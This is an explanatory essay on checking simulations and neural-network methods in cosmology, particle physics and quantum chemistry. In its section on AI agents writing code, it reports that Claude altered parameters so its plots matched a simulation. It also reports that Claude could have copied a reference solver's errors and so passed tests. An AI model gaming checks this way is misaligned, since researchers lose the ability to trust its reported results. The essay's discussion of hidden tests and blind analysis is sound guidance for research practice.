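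Gueguen argues that robustness isn't enough to make a cosmological simulation trustworthy, because convergence alone gives equally good reasons to accept two incompatible answers in van den Bosch and Ogiya's results. Most simulators since 2003 have followed a rule that shortens the softening length as the number of particles grows. Under this rule, the average result hardly changes as resolution improves, and the subhalo always disappears within about eight billion years. With many more particles and much less softening than the rule prescribes, the results again seem to converge, but the subhalo survives for more than 13 billion years.

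Her other example is more troubling because an error produced the stability itself. Simulated haloes have a sharp peak of density at the centre, while many real dwarf galaxies seem to have a flatter one. Anton Baushev and colleagues simulated an isolated halo in perfect balance, in which each particle should keep the same energy and angular momentum. These values changed significantly even between consecutive saved steps, because the heavy particles were deflecting one another. But about as many particles drifted inwards as outwards, so the density peak stayed in place. A check on total energy might not reveal this error, because one particle can gain the energy another loses.

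These examples show that a stable result can be wrong, but Gueguen's claim that there is no reason to prefer either subhalo result is too pessimistic. A plateau over a limited range of settings is weaker evidence than the convergence test in the table above, where the changes shrink at a predicted rate. The run in which the subhalo survives also has more particles and less softening, so it more closely approximates the equations the program is meant to solve. Researchers can also explain how the coarser settings destroy subhaloes.

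Gueguen proposes a remedy she calls "crucial" simulations. These are tests, like those of van den Bosch and Ogiya and of Baushev, designed so that a physical cause and a numerical one would produce different outcomes. *Validating the Universe in a Box* (2020) similarly recommends isolating possible sources of error and ruling them out one at a time. This is slow and only works for errors that somebody has thought of, but it can expose a mistake that all the codes share.

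A test in a simplified setting doesn't show how much the error matters in a full simulation. *Why artificial disruption is not a concern for current cosmological simulations* (He, Han and Li, 2024) examines subhaloes in Aquarius, a set of very detailed simulations of Milky Way-sized haloes. Of the subhaloes that had fallen directly into the main halo, 83% were still there at the end. Most of those that vanished had first belonged to another subhalo, often after an early collision with a clump of similar size. The team used separate simulations and a simpler model to confirm that such objects really do lose mass very fast, and concluded that artificial destruction is not a main concern for subhaloes with more than about 300 particles.

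Chiang and colleagues' results for Bolshoi, a simulation of a much larger volume, were less reassuring. By their criterion, about half of its subhaloes with more than 50 particles are too poorly resolved for their masses to be reliable. The two studies' results differ partly because Bolshoi's particles are over 10,000 times heavier than those He and colleagues used. But some of the failing subhaloes in Bolshoi had more than 5,000 particles when they fell into their host haloes, which is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 300 particles.

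Artificial destruction has a smaller effect on the total number of subhaloes. *The tidal evolution of dark matter substructure* (2021) found that it changes the statistics by much less than the factor of two estimated earlier. Chiang and colleagues, citing this work, put the effect on the number of subhaloes of a given mass at up to 20%. An error of this size still matters when subhaloes are used to identify dark matter, because some rival theories predict fewer small ones. Some researchers now correct for it. *Dwarf Galaxies at Cosmic Noon* (2025), for instance, replaces unreliable subhaloes with "orphans", whose later history comes from a separate model.

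### Comparing a simulation with the only universe there is

Validating a simulation requires observations, and there is only one observable universe. Astronomers can treat distant regions of the sky as separate samples, which gives them many galaxies to compare but very few examples of the largest structures.

Researchers know the universe's starting conditions only statistically, so they usually compare populations of galaxies, not individual ones. Even with known starting conditions, the details of one galaxy can depend on small numerical differences. In one Aquila run, a satellite galaxy had recently hit the main galaxy and damaged its disc. In most of the other runs, the same satellite had not yet arrived. *Variability in Cosmological Hydrodynamical Simulations* (2026) uses a single massive cluster to examine how far such chance and numerical effects limit what a simulation can predict.

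A larger problem is that modellers have already used some of the observations to tune their recipes. In nearly all the Aquila codes, the developers had set the rate of star formation by matching an observed relation between the density of gas and the stars it forms. A simulated galaxy that follows this relation is therefore only weak evidence that the recipe is right. The modellers have to test the recipe against observations they did not use to tune it.

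The Aquila galaxies did badly on such tests. Most had too many stars, packed too closely together. Only three of the 13 had about the mass of stars expected for their halo, and only one of those had a recognisable disc. If the teams had tuned their recipes to match the expected mass of stars and checked nothing else, all three would have looked like successes.

Gueguen adds that tuning makes it harder to use observations to find numerical errors. If a simulation matches observations, the match may come from the theory or from the settings. Modellers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which observations they will tune to and which they will keep for testing. However, they usually know the reserved observations already, and they may keep revising a recipe until it passes. Predicting something that nobody has measured yet is a stronger test, and new telescopes regularly make such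 tests possible.

### When an AI agent writes or tunes the code

According to *MadAgents* (2026), it is becoming standard to provide language-model agents that help set up, run and analyse cosmological simulation tools.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) documents a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new version of a related kind of program, called a Boltzmann solver, over a few days. Boltzmann solvers calculate how light and matter evolved in the early universe, and cosmologists use the results to interpret the radiation left over from that period and to set up simulations. Mishra-Sharma, who works at Anthropic and gave Claude the task, says he lacked the expertise to write the solver himself in a reasonable time.

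Claude continually tested its program against CLASS, an established human-written solver. The target was agreement to within 0.1%, about as closely as CLASS agrees with CAMB, its main alternative. The new program came within 1% across its outputs, but it did not match CLASS acceptably in every situation, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider it ready for production use. For a while Claude tested the program on only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could have missed errors that appear with other sets. It also spent hours on bugs that he says a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

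CLASS gave Claude a precise standard to meet, so someone outside the field could supervise the work. But Claude had the source code of CLASS, so agreement between its program and CLASS is weaker evidence than agreement between CLASS and CAMB. If CLASS contains a mistake, Claude may have copied it, and copying it would have helped the program pass the tests.

In particle physics, *From nested soft-collinear subtraction to NNLO QCD predictions with large language models* (2026) reports that coding agents turned a complicated formula into programs that calculate precise corrections for collisions producing a Higgs boson. The paper argues that such a program, once it passes the usual tests, is as robust as a human-written one that passes them. This is reasonable if the tests are demanding and the agent could not adjust the program merely to pass them. When Schwartz worked with Claude, it altered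 parameters to make its plots match a simulation, which is a reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent. The usual tests can also miss errors in code that people wrote, as the subhaloes show.

Tuning a simulation is easier to hand over to AI. Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, let a language model choose which simulation settings to try next. When they gave it documentation and informal advice of the kind an experienced scientist would have, it tuned the simulation about as well as existing automated methods in a fraction of the computing time.

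The model's reasons for choosing a setting need not matter much, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the simulation with the final settings, which are a short list of numbers. It is harder to know which observations can still serve as independent tests. A language model was probably trained on reports of many of the measurements that the researchers meant to reserve, and it may choose settings that those reports link to good results. Human experts may also have seen these measurements, but researchers can ask them what they knew. Researchers can limit the problem by recording every trial, including the failures, and by testing the tuned simulation on measurements published after the model's training ended.

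## Can a neural network that replaces or interprets a simulation be checked?

Even a well-checked simulation is often too slow to run as many times as scientists need. To measure how much matter the universe contains, for example, a cosmologist has to compare the data with predictions for many possible amounts, and can rarely run a full simulation for each. Neural networks help in two ways. An emulator replaces the simulation with a fast approximation. In simulation-based inference, a network trained on many simulated datasets estimates which parameters could have produced the real data.

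People have to judge such a network by its output. They can test thoroughly whether that output matches the simulation, but it is much harder to test whether the simulation matches nature.

### Imitating a slow simulation

To build an emulator, cosmologists run a detailed simulation at many combinations of parameters and train a network to predict a result, such as how strongly matter clumps at each scale. The network can then predict that result for combinations they didn't run. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich explain in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) that this makes it possible to estimate parameters when the full simulation would take too long.

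Particle physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have a similar problem. A program called Geant4 tracks every particle through the detector's material, which takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision, and an analysis may need one to ten billion simulated collisions. Even at one second each, a billion collisions would take 32 years on a single processor. According to Grosso and colleagues, networks that generate the detector's response directly can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

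Checking an emulator is fairly straightforward because the original simulation supplies the right answers. Researchers compare the network's output with simulation runs they kept out of its training. *Ultra Fast Calorimeter Simulation with Generative Machine Learning on FPGAs* (2026) does this for a calorimeter, the part of a detector that measures a particle's energy by absorbing it. The paper compares the network with the Geant4 simulation on the energy in each small cell, the total energy, and the shape of the shower of secondary particles.

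Each of these comparisons uses a histogram of one quantity, which can hide a mistake in how quantities are related. Suppose wide showers usually deposit more energy in Geant4's simulations, but a network generates each shower's width and energy independently. Both histograms could match Geant4's perfectly, and an analysis that relied on the relationship would still give wrong results.

To look for such mistakes, physicists can train a second network to tell the emulator's output from the simulation's. If it does better than chance, the two outputs differ. But Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, warn that the second network may rely on a very small difference, so a high score doesn't show that the emulator's errors are large enough to matter. A low score may only mean that the second network was poorly trained.

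Physicists can tolerate some errors in an emulator if they measure them on independent data, correct for them and include any remaining error in the final uncertainty. This works for smooth errors, but Grosso and colleagues point out that it may fail if the network leaves out a rare kind of event altogether or produces impossible events.

### Working backwards from data to parameters

A simulation produces data from parameters, but scientists usually need to infer the parameters from data. In principle, they can do this with Bayes' theorem. They start with a prior, which gives the probability of each parameter value before they see the data. They multiply it by the likelihood, the probability of the data for each value, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each value given the data.

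Nobody can calculate the likelihood of the observed data, because a simulated collision or universe involves a huge number of random intermediate steps and the calculation would have to add up every route through them that could lead to that data. The simulation itself can still be run, given enough computing power.

Simulation-based inference draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset for each, and trains a network on the pairs. Given a new dataset, the network estimates the posterior. Cosmologists can apply this to a whole map of the sky without first reducing it to a few summary numbers, which might lose information.

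In another version, common in particle physics, the network estimates how much more probable a collision is under one set of parameters than under another. Physicists then multiply these ratios over all the collisions, so small errors can compound. If every ratio is 0.1% too high, the product over 10,000 collisions is about 22,000 times too high.

ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the LHC, has used this approach. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes how ATLAS dealt with uncertain quantities that affect the data but are not the target of the measurement, such as the calibration of the detector. There were too many to feed into one network, so the physicists learned a separate correction for each, using simulations with the quantity at, above and below its standard value. These corrections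 are most reliable when the uncertain quantities have nearly independent effects.

A network that infers parameters is harder to check than an emulator because the simulation supplies only the parameter value that produced each dataset, not a correct posterior to compare with the network's. Suppose the network assigns 95% probability to the range from 0.28 to 0.32, and the true value is 0.31. That single result is very little evidence about whether 95% was the right probability, so researchers have to test many such ranges together.

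### Testing the network's uncertainty

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this idea into a standard procedure:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior. This is the true value.
2. Simulate a dataset with that value.
3. Give the dataset to the network and draw, say, 99 values from the posterior it produces.
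4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true value. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank.
5. Repeat with new values, perhaps 1,000 times.
6. Check whether all ranks occur about equally often.

If the network's posterior is correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 numbers. Over 1,000 repeats, with the ranks divided into 20 equal ranges, each range should contain the true value about 50 times, with chance variation usually between 32 and 68.

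The pattern of any departure from uniform ranks helps diagnose the problem. If the network is overconfident, its posteriors are too narrow, so the true value often falls below or above nearly all the draws and the ranks pile up near 0 and 99. If the posteriors are too wide, the ranks cluster in the middle. A network that systematically overestimates the parameter gives too many low ranks.

A related test measures coverage, which is how often the network's intervals contain the true value. Suppose a network gives 100 intervals, each supposed to contain the true value with 95% probability, and only 80 do. If the intervals were correct, typically between 91 and 99 would contain it, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The intervals are too narrow, and if the errors follow a bell curve, they need to be about one and a half times as wide.

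A network can pass both tests without learning anything from the data. Dax and colleagues give the example of a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior. The true values were drawn from the prior, so 95% of them lie in the prior's 95% interval. The network's uncertainties are therefore right on average, and it passes both tests perfectly. Researchers therefore also have to measure how much narrower the posterior is than the prior.

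Averaging can hide other faults. If a network's 95% intervals contain the truth 100% of the time for faint galaxies and 90% of the time for bright ones, and the two are equally common, the overall coverage is 95%, even though the intervals for bright galaxies are too narrow. The result of the check also depends on which quantity researchers rank, as *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasises. Each parameter might pass separately while a combination of two parameters fails.

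### How common is overconfidence?

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage for the leading methods on seven problems, ranging from an artificial test case to models of predators and prey, gravitational waves, and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter. Every method they tested could produce overconfident posteriors. The problem isn't confined to neural networks, because some of these methods are older techniques that use no network and keep only the simulations resembling the data.

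They argue that overconfidence is worse than excessive caution. An interval that is too narrow can rule out the right value and send other researchers in the wrong direction, while one that is too wide only leaves in some wrong values that a later experiment can still rule out. Standard measures of accuracy don't distinguish between these errors. In one of their examples, an overconfident posterior and a cautious one both score 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means identical to the correct posterior and 1 means completely separate from it.

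This argument is convincing for measurements that other people will build on, but Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note that inflated uncertainties make an analysis less sensitive and its result harder to interpret. In the extreme case, a network that always returned the prior would be the safest, but its output would contain no information from the data.

As one remedy, Hermans and colleagues trained several networks and averaged their posteriors. If the posteriors place the parameter in different ranges, their average is wider than any one of them. The method improved coverage on average, but it can't correct a mistake that all the networks share.

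Since then, researchers have developed tests that check the posterior for particular datasets rather than on average over all of them. In one, a classifier is given each simulated dataset with either its true parameter value or a value drawn from the network's posterior, and predicts which it is. Where the classifier does better than chance, the posterior is wrong for that kind of data. Others have proposed coverage tests that a network can pass only if its posterior is correct.

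A stronger check is possible when physicists can calculate the likelihood after all, as they often can for gravitational waves. They draw parameter values from the network's posterior and give each value a weight:

weight = prior × likelihood / probability density according to the network

If the network is right, all the weights are equal. If it is somewhat wrong, the weights correct the result. If a few values have nearly all the weight, the network is badly wrong. Dax and colleagues rate this among the strongest tests available. Its main weakness is that it can't reweight values the network never produces.

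Overconfidence is still an active problem. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits the 2021 results and still treats perfect posteriors as unattainable and avoiding overconfidence as the realistic goal. It adds that the results don't cover some newer types of network, which appeared after the comparison. Dax and colleagues call the lack of a universal test the field's most important open challenge, and say that analyses producing new scientific results are still fairly rare.

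### When the simulator is wrong

The rank and coverage tests use data from the simulator, so they can't show that the simulator is wrong. Hermans and colleagues explicitly assume that it is right. This assumption fails under misspecification, which means that the real system lies outside everything the simulator can produce.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a simulator treats an instrument's reading as the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the prior is very broad, a well-trained network will give the reading plus or minus 1.96 as its 95% interval. In tests on simulated data, 95% of the intervals contain the truth. But suppose the real instrument also reads too high:

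| Error in the real instrument | Coverage in the simulated test | Coverage on real data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 1 unit too high | 95% | 83% |
| 2 units too high | 95% | 48% |

The middle column never changes, because the test never uses the real instrument.

Cosmologists don't know the true parameters of the universe, so they test a network on a second simulator that stands in for it. The CAMELS project provides thousands of simulations for this purpose, grouped into suites that use different codes and different recipes for the effects of stars and black holes. Researchers train a network on one suite and test it on another, whose parameters they know. Networks that were accurate on their own suite have often given biased answers on a different one, particularly when they relied on gas or galaxy properties, which depend heavily on the recipes. Networks that used maps of the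 total mass have transferred better between suites.

Such a failure is strong evidence that the network has learned something specific to one code, and at least one of the codes must differ from nature in that respect. Success is weaker evidence because all the suites could share an error, as many simulations did with the artificial destruction of subhaloes. Training on several suites makes a network less dependent on any one recipe, but Grosso and colleagues caution that the truth may lie outside the range of the available models.

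Other tests use the real data:

| Test | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | Run the simulator with the inferred parameters and see whether the real data look typical of the output | An error that a wrong parameter value can imitate |
| Classifier test | Train a network to tell real data from simulated data | Whether the difference affects the measurement |
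| Splitting the data | Compare results from different periods, energies or instruments | An error that affects every part in the same way |
| Stress test | Simulate data under one theory and analyse them under another | An error that nobody thought of simulating |

The faulty instrument would pass a posterior predictive check, because the network infers a value that is 2 units too high, the simulator produces readings around that value, and the real reading falls among them. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe this general problem, in which a model fits the data well but is wrong in a way that biases the answer. A test can also detect a real difference that has little effect on the quantity of interest.

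A second instrument would expose the fault unless it had the same one. Cosmologists use this approach to compare the early universe with the late one. They fit their standard model to the radiation left over from the Big Bang and use it to predict the present expansion rate. The prediction disagrees with measurements based on supernovae and other distance indicators, a discrepancy known as the Hubble tension. The discrepancy shows that something is wrong, but physicists are still arguing over whether the cause is new physics or an unrecognised error in the measurements.

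The stress test extends the rank test to an error that researchers already suspect. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) explains that the ranks should no longer be uniform if the data come from a different model than the one used to analyse them. The size of the departure from uniformity shows how well a method copes with that error.

Nobody can give a general success rate for these tests, since that would require a list of all the ways simulators go wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no single test is enough and that no combination can confirm that a model is right. They recommend using several tests sensitive to different faults, fixing any faults found, and rerunning the tests.

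Researchers also have to be careful about which disagreements between the data and the simulator they correct, because a disagreement can be a discovery. In 1998 two teams measuring how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. They discovered this because their model was misspecified and the data didn't fit it. An analysis designed to absorb every disagreement could have hidden the acceleration.

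### Correcting a network's mistakes exactly

Physicists who use lattice field theory are in a better position. They replace continuous space and time with a grid and average a quantity over all possible arrangements of a field on that grid. Each arrangement, or configuration, has a probability proportional to e^(−S), where S, the action, is a number they can calculate from the theory. There are too many configurations to include them all, so a computer draws a representative sample.

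Traditional methods usually change one configuration slightly to get the next, and it can take a great many steps to reach one that is really different. In 2019 Michael Albergo, Gurtej Kanwar and Phiala Shanahan proposed having a neural network generate complete new configurations instead. The network only approximates the right probabilities, so they combined it with an old rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, that decides whether to accept each proposal:

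chance of acceptance = the smaller of 1 and [p(new) × q(old)] / [p(old) × q(new)]

Here p is the correct probability of a configuration and q is the probability that the network proposes it. If the computer rejects the proposal, it counts the old configuration again. Researchers need to know p only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels out. They also need to know q, so they use a type of network that lets them calculate it.

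Suppose there are only two configurations, A and B, with correct probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a poor network proposes each half the time.

| Move | Chance of proposal | Chance of acceptance | Chance of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B to A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If 800 of 1,000 separate runs are at A and 200 are at B, then at the next step about 800 × 0.125 = 100 move from A to B, and about 200 × 0.5 = 100 move from B to A. The proportions stay at 80% and 20%, although the network proposes A and B equally often. Runs that start in other proportions soon approach these. If half start at A, 69% are there after one step, 76% after two and 79.8% after five.

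The proportions are guaranteed to be right in the long run as long as the network has some chance of proposing every possible configuration, regardless of how it was trained or whether anyone understands it. Grosso and colleagues cite lattice calculations as a case where an imperfect network slows the work but doesn't bias the result.

A finite run can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the network proposes A only once in 1,000 times. A run that starts at B will take about 1,000 steps on average to reach A, and there is a 61% chance that it won't get there in the first 500. Anyone who stopped then would estimate A's probability as zero, when it is 0.8. The acceptance rate wouldn't reveal the error, because every proposal in such a run is B and the rule accepts all of them, giving the same 100% rate as a perfect network.

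If the run reaches A, it stays there for about 4,000 steps on average, which eventually restores the balance of 80 to 20. Physicists can guard against stopping too early by starting several runs from different configurations, or by comparing the result with one from a traditional method. In this example, a run that started at A would give a very different result from one that started at B.

The correction works because physicists can calculate S for any configuration the network proposes. Cosmologists usually have no comparable formula for the probability of a map of the sky. Even on the lattice, the guarantee covers only the calculation, so physicists must still check that the grid is fine enough and that the theory describes nature.

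### What physicists ask for before a discovery claim

The review by Grosso and colleagues is part of VERaiPHY, a series of articles that aims to set standards for machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. Its recommendations are non-binding guidelines that depend on what a network is for. If a network that selects interesting collisions misses some, the experiment needs more data, but the conclusion can still be valid as long as physicists know how many it misses. If the network is part of the statistical model behind the conclusion, the result has to include the network's own uncertainty.

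Particle physicists traditionally claim a discovery only at five sigma, meaning chance alone would produce such a strong signal about three times in ten million. They adopted this threshold after several weaker signals disappeared. This happened again in 2015, when LHC physicists saw a 3.9-sigma excess of photon pairs that vanished when they collected more data.

Searching in many places makes chance signals more likely. If a fluctuation has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing at any particular energy, a search through 100 independent energies has nearly a 10% chance of finding one. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains that physicists have to correct for this "look-elsewhere effect". Networks that scan data for anything unusual make the correction harder because they may consider a vast number of possible signals. Grosso and colleagues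 therefore recommend using data the network hasn't seen to test a signal it has found.

Even a very high statistical significance does not rule out errors that the analysis omits. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal turned out to come from dust in our galaxy. If a network flags an anomaly, physicists therefore need to know which features of the data are unusual so they can look for an ordinary explanation.

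Blind analysis protects against a different mistake. Researchers who can see the result may stop looking for errors once they get the answer they expect. In a blind analysis, they hide the result until they have settled the method, for example by adding a secret number to it, leaving out the most sensitive data, or practising on simulated data.

Grosso and colleagues want the same rule for AI agents that write and run analyses. The agent should develop its method only on simulated data and apply it to the real data once at the end. This wouldn't stop an agent from adjusting its results to match a simulation, as Claude did in Schwartz's project. Grosso and colleagues also point out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, so people still have to read the agent's code and check its intermediate results.

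A hidden-signal test checks whether an analysis would detect a real signal. Someone secretly adds an artificial signal to the data, and the analysts search for it without knowing whether it is there. In 2010 a small group within the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave collaborations did this. Their colleagues found the signal and prepared a paper about it before learning that it was fake. Testing the analysis on data without a signal is just as necessary, because an analysis that finds hidden signals may also report signals that don't exist.

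Passing a test with a hidden signal shows only that the analysis can find similar signals. Amram and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that no test can be sensitive to every possible departure from the expected data. They suggest running several kinds of search that rely on different assumptions.

Finally, Grosso and colleagues ask for independent confirmation. The LHC has two large general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, which often carry out similar analyses and keep their results from each other until publication. Comparing their results protects well against faults in one detector or one team's code, but less well against a mistake in a collision simulation if both teams trained their networks on that simulation.

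## How far can predictions about atoms be checked by calculation alone?

Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs atoms and molecules in 1926. Soon afterwards, Paul Dirac remarked that the laws behind all of chemistry were now completely known but led to equations too complicated to solve (recalled in Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules*). They are still too complicated to solve for anything larger than a few atoms. Chemists can usually make a substance and measure it, but a computer can produce thousands of predictions in the time one experiment takes, so researchers check many predictions only against other calculations.

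The equation is hard to solve because its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so its wavefunction depends on thirty coordinates. Storing the wavefunction at just ten values of each coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers.

### Density functional theory

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest possible energy of a set of electrons, called the ground-state energy, depends only on their density. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are. Density functional theory (DFT), in the form that Kohn and Lu Sham gave it a year later, writes the energy as a sum:

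E = kinetic energy + attraction to the nuclei + average repulsion between electrons + E_xc

The kinetic energy here is that of imaginary electrons that have the right density but don't interact, which a computer can calculate. The last term, the exchange–correlation energy, includes everything the other terms leave out, such as the way electrons avoid one another. An exact formula for it exists in principle, but nobody knows a usable one, so researchers choose among hundreds of approximations, called functionals. PBE is especially common for crystals.

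Two programs that use the same functional should give the same answer. In *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016) tested 15 programs in 40 variants on 71 crystals, each made of a single element. They found that recent methods differed from one another about as much as high-precision experiments do, while older methods agreed less well.

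*How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 960 crystals: four pure forms and six oxides of each element from hydrogen to curium. For every crystal, two programs calculated the energy at seven volumes, from 6% below to 6% above a reference volume. A curve through the seven points gives the crystal's stiffness and the volume at which its energy is lowest. The two programs' lowest-energy volumes differed by less than 0.1% for 93% of the crystals, and their stiffnesses by less than 1% for 97%. Bosoni and colleagues then used the results to find and correct faults in faster programs.

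Most of the 960 crystals don't exist in nature, but this doesn't matter because the test is for verification, not validation. All the calculations used PBE, and Bosoni and colleagues say they did not test whether PBE is accurate. It typically overestimates the size of crystals by a few per cent, an error many times greater than the differences between the two programs.

Agreement between programs also depends on matching their settings. For example, programs slightly blur the boundary between filled and empty electron states to make the calculation more stable. For erbium in the diamond structure, the energy curve can have two minima at very different volumes, and the method and amount of blurring determine which one is lower.

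### Ranking wavefunctions that nobody understands

Researchers who work with the wavefunction instead of the density have a test that doesn't depend on a functional. It is called the variational principle. Take any trial wavefunction, however someone found it, and calculate its average energy:

E(trial) = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … ≥ E₀

Here E₀ is the true ground-state energy, E₁ and E₂ are higher energy levels, and each p is the probability that measuring the trial state's energy would give the corresponding level. The trial energy is an average of these levels, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't be below the lowest one, E₀.

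For hydrogen, a trial wavefunction that falls off with distance r from the nucleus as e^(−ar) has energy a²/2 − a in atomic units. Setting a = 0.8 gives −0.48, and a = 1 gives −0.50. The best possible bell curve gives about −0.42. The wavefunction with a = 1 is the best of the three because it has the lowest energy, and one can rank them this way without knowing that −0.50 is the exact answer.

A neural network can serve as the trial wavefunction. Pfau, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks*, introduced one called FermiNet, whose design guarantees that its output changes sign when two electrons swap places, as quantum mechanics requires. Training adjusts the network to lower the wavefunction's energy, so it needs no examples with known answers. FermiNet was more accurate than earlier trial wavefunctions for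 a range of atoms and small molecules. *Gold-standard solutions to the Schrödinger equation using deep learning* (2022) combined it with parts of a rival network, PauliNet, and reported the most accurate variational energies published until then for several atoms and molecules. *Smart Machine Learning for Solving the Full Electron-Nuclear Schrödinger Equation* (2026) extends the approach by treating the nuclei together with the electrons.

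Anyone who has the FermiNet network can recalculate its energy without knowing what any of its roughly 700,000 adjustable numbers does. The network therefore works much like a certificate for the claim that the true energy is no higher than the calculated one. But chemists usually want to know more than that, and the variational principle leaves three gaps.

The bound doesn't reveal how far the trial energy is from the true one. Someone who had only the hydrogen wavefunction with a = 0.8 could not tell from −0.48 that 0.02 was missing. A further test helps here. In an exact solution, a quantity called the local energy is the same for every arrangement of the electrons. For the hydrogen example it is

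−a²/2 + (a − 1)/r

which is constant only if a = 1. A large spread in the local energy therefore exposes a poor wavefunction. A small spread is less conclusive, because the exact wavefunctions of the higher energy levels pass this test too.

Chemists mostly need differences between energies, which have no such bound. Suppose two identical molecules each have a true energy of −50, and the pair has −103, so the binding energy is 3. One method might give −49.5 for each molecule and −101 for the pair, for a binding energy of 2. Another might give −49 and −102.5, for a binding energy of 4.5. All these calculated energies satisfy the bound, but the first binding energy is too low and the second is too high.

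The network's energy also has a sampling error, because a computer estimates it by averaging over random arrangements of the electrons. If the trial energy is 0.01 above the true energy and the standard error is also 0.01, about one run in six will give an estimate below the true energy. Reporting the lowest of many runs makes this more likely. Longer sampling reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct an imperfect wavefunction, whereas the accept-or-reject rule of lattice field theory removes a network's bias in a long enough run.

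### Two reference methods disagree

For molecules too large for an exact solution, chemists have relied mainly on two methods to check those that need less computation. One of them, coupled cluster theory, starts from a simple wavefunction, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, and adds corrections for electrons that shift singly, in pairs, in threes and so on. The version called CCSD(T), which chemists often call the gold standard, includes the corrections for single electrons and pairs and estimates the correction for threes.

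Diffusion Monte Carlo instead moves a large population of random arrangements of the electrons according to rules that gradually filter out everything except the ground state. A wavefunction has positive and negative regions, and the method requires the locations of the boundaries between them, called nodes. Nobody knows these locations exactly, so researchers take the nodes from a simpler calculation, which is called the fixed-node approximation.

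The two methods make such different approximations that agreement between them is good evidence. In *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods*, Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2021) compared them on pairs and clusters of molecules held together by weak forces. For nine molecular pairs of 22 to 24 atoms, the binding energies agreed within the error bars or fell outside them by no more than 0.1 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol chemical accuracy.

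For three of the eight larger complexes, the methods disagreed. The worst case was a buckyball, a cage of 60 carbon atoms, inside a molecular ring. Coupled cluster gave a binding energy of 41.7 kcal/mol and diffusion Monte Carlo gave 31.1, a gap of 7.6 kcal/mol after allowing for both error bars. The binding energy of this complex is about a ten-thousandth of its total energy, so an error of 0.001% in the total would change the binding energy by about 10% if it did not cancel out.

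Al-Hamdani and colleagues also ran two popular forms of DFT on the same complexes. One agreed with coupled cluster and the other with diffusion Monte Carlo. A researcher with only one of these reference methods would have judged whichever form of DFT agreed with it to be better. Experiment couldn't easily settle which was better, because a measurement also includes the effects of heat and solvent, which are hard to separate from such a weak attraction.

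Schäfer and colleagues attribute the disagreement with diffusion Monte Carlo to an error in CCSD(T). Its estimate of the effect of three electrons moving together omits a term that would weaken the calculated attraction between molecules whose electrons shift easily. The omission matters more in large molecules. They restored the term in a method called CCSD(cT), which brought the results close to diffusion Monte Carlo. For the buckyball, they could only estimate the correction, and a gap of 2.1 kcal/mol remained beyond the error bars.

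They write that they have "unequivocally" identified the main source of the discrepancy. Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026) disagree in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*. CCSD(cT) imitates a method that fully treats excitations of three electrons at once but leaves out those of four, which tend to strengthen the binding again. The table shows the consequences for two coronene molecules, which are flat sheets of carbon rings edged with hydrogen. Values from Fishman and colleagues are converted from kilojoules.

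| Method | Source | Binding energy (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| CCSD(T) | Schäfer and colleagues | 21.1 ± 0.5 |
| CCSD(T) | Fishman and colleagues | 20.7 ± 0.2 |
| CCSD(cT) | Schäfer and colleagues | 19.3 ± 0.5 |
| Full threes, no fours | Fishman and colleagues, estimated | 18.9 ± 0.4 |
| Full threes, approximate fours | Fishman and colleagues, estimated | 19.9 ± 0.3 |
| Diffusion Monte Carlo | Al-Hamdani and colleagues | 18.1 ± 0.8 |

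Fishman and colleagues estimate that including quadruple excitations undoes about half of the change from treating triple excitations fully. CCSD(T) would then overestimate the binding by less than 1 kcal/mol, and they suspect that the fixed-node approximation makes diffusion Monte Carlo underestimate it. Their argument seriously challenges the 2025 explanation, since agreement with diffusion Monte Carlo isn't evidence for CCSD(cT) if diffusion Monte Carlo is wrong. But they could not calculate the effect of quadruple excitations for coronene directly and inferred it from stacks of other ring molecules.

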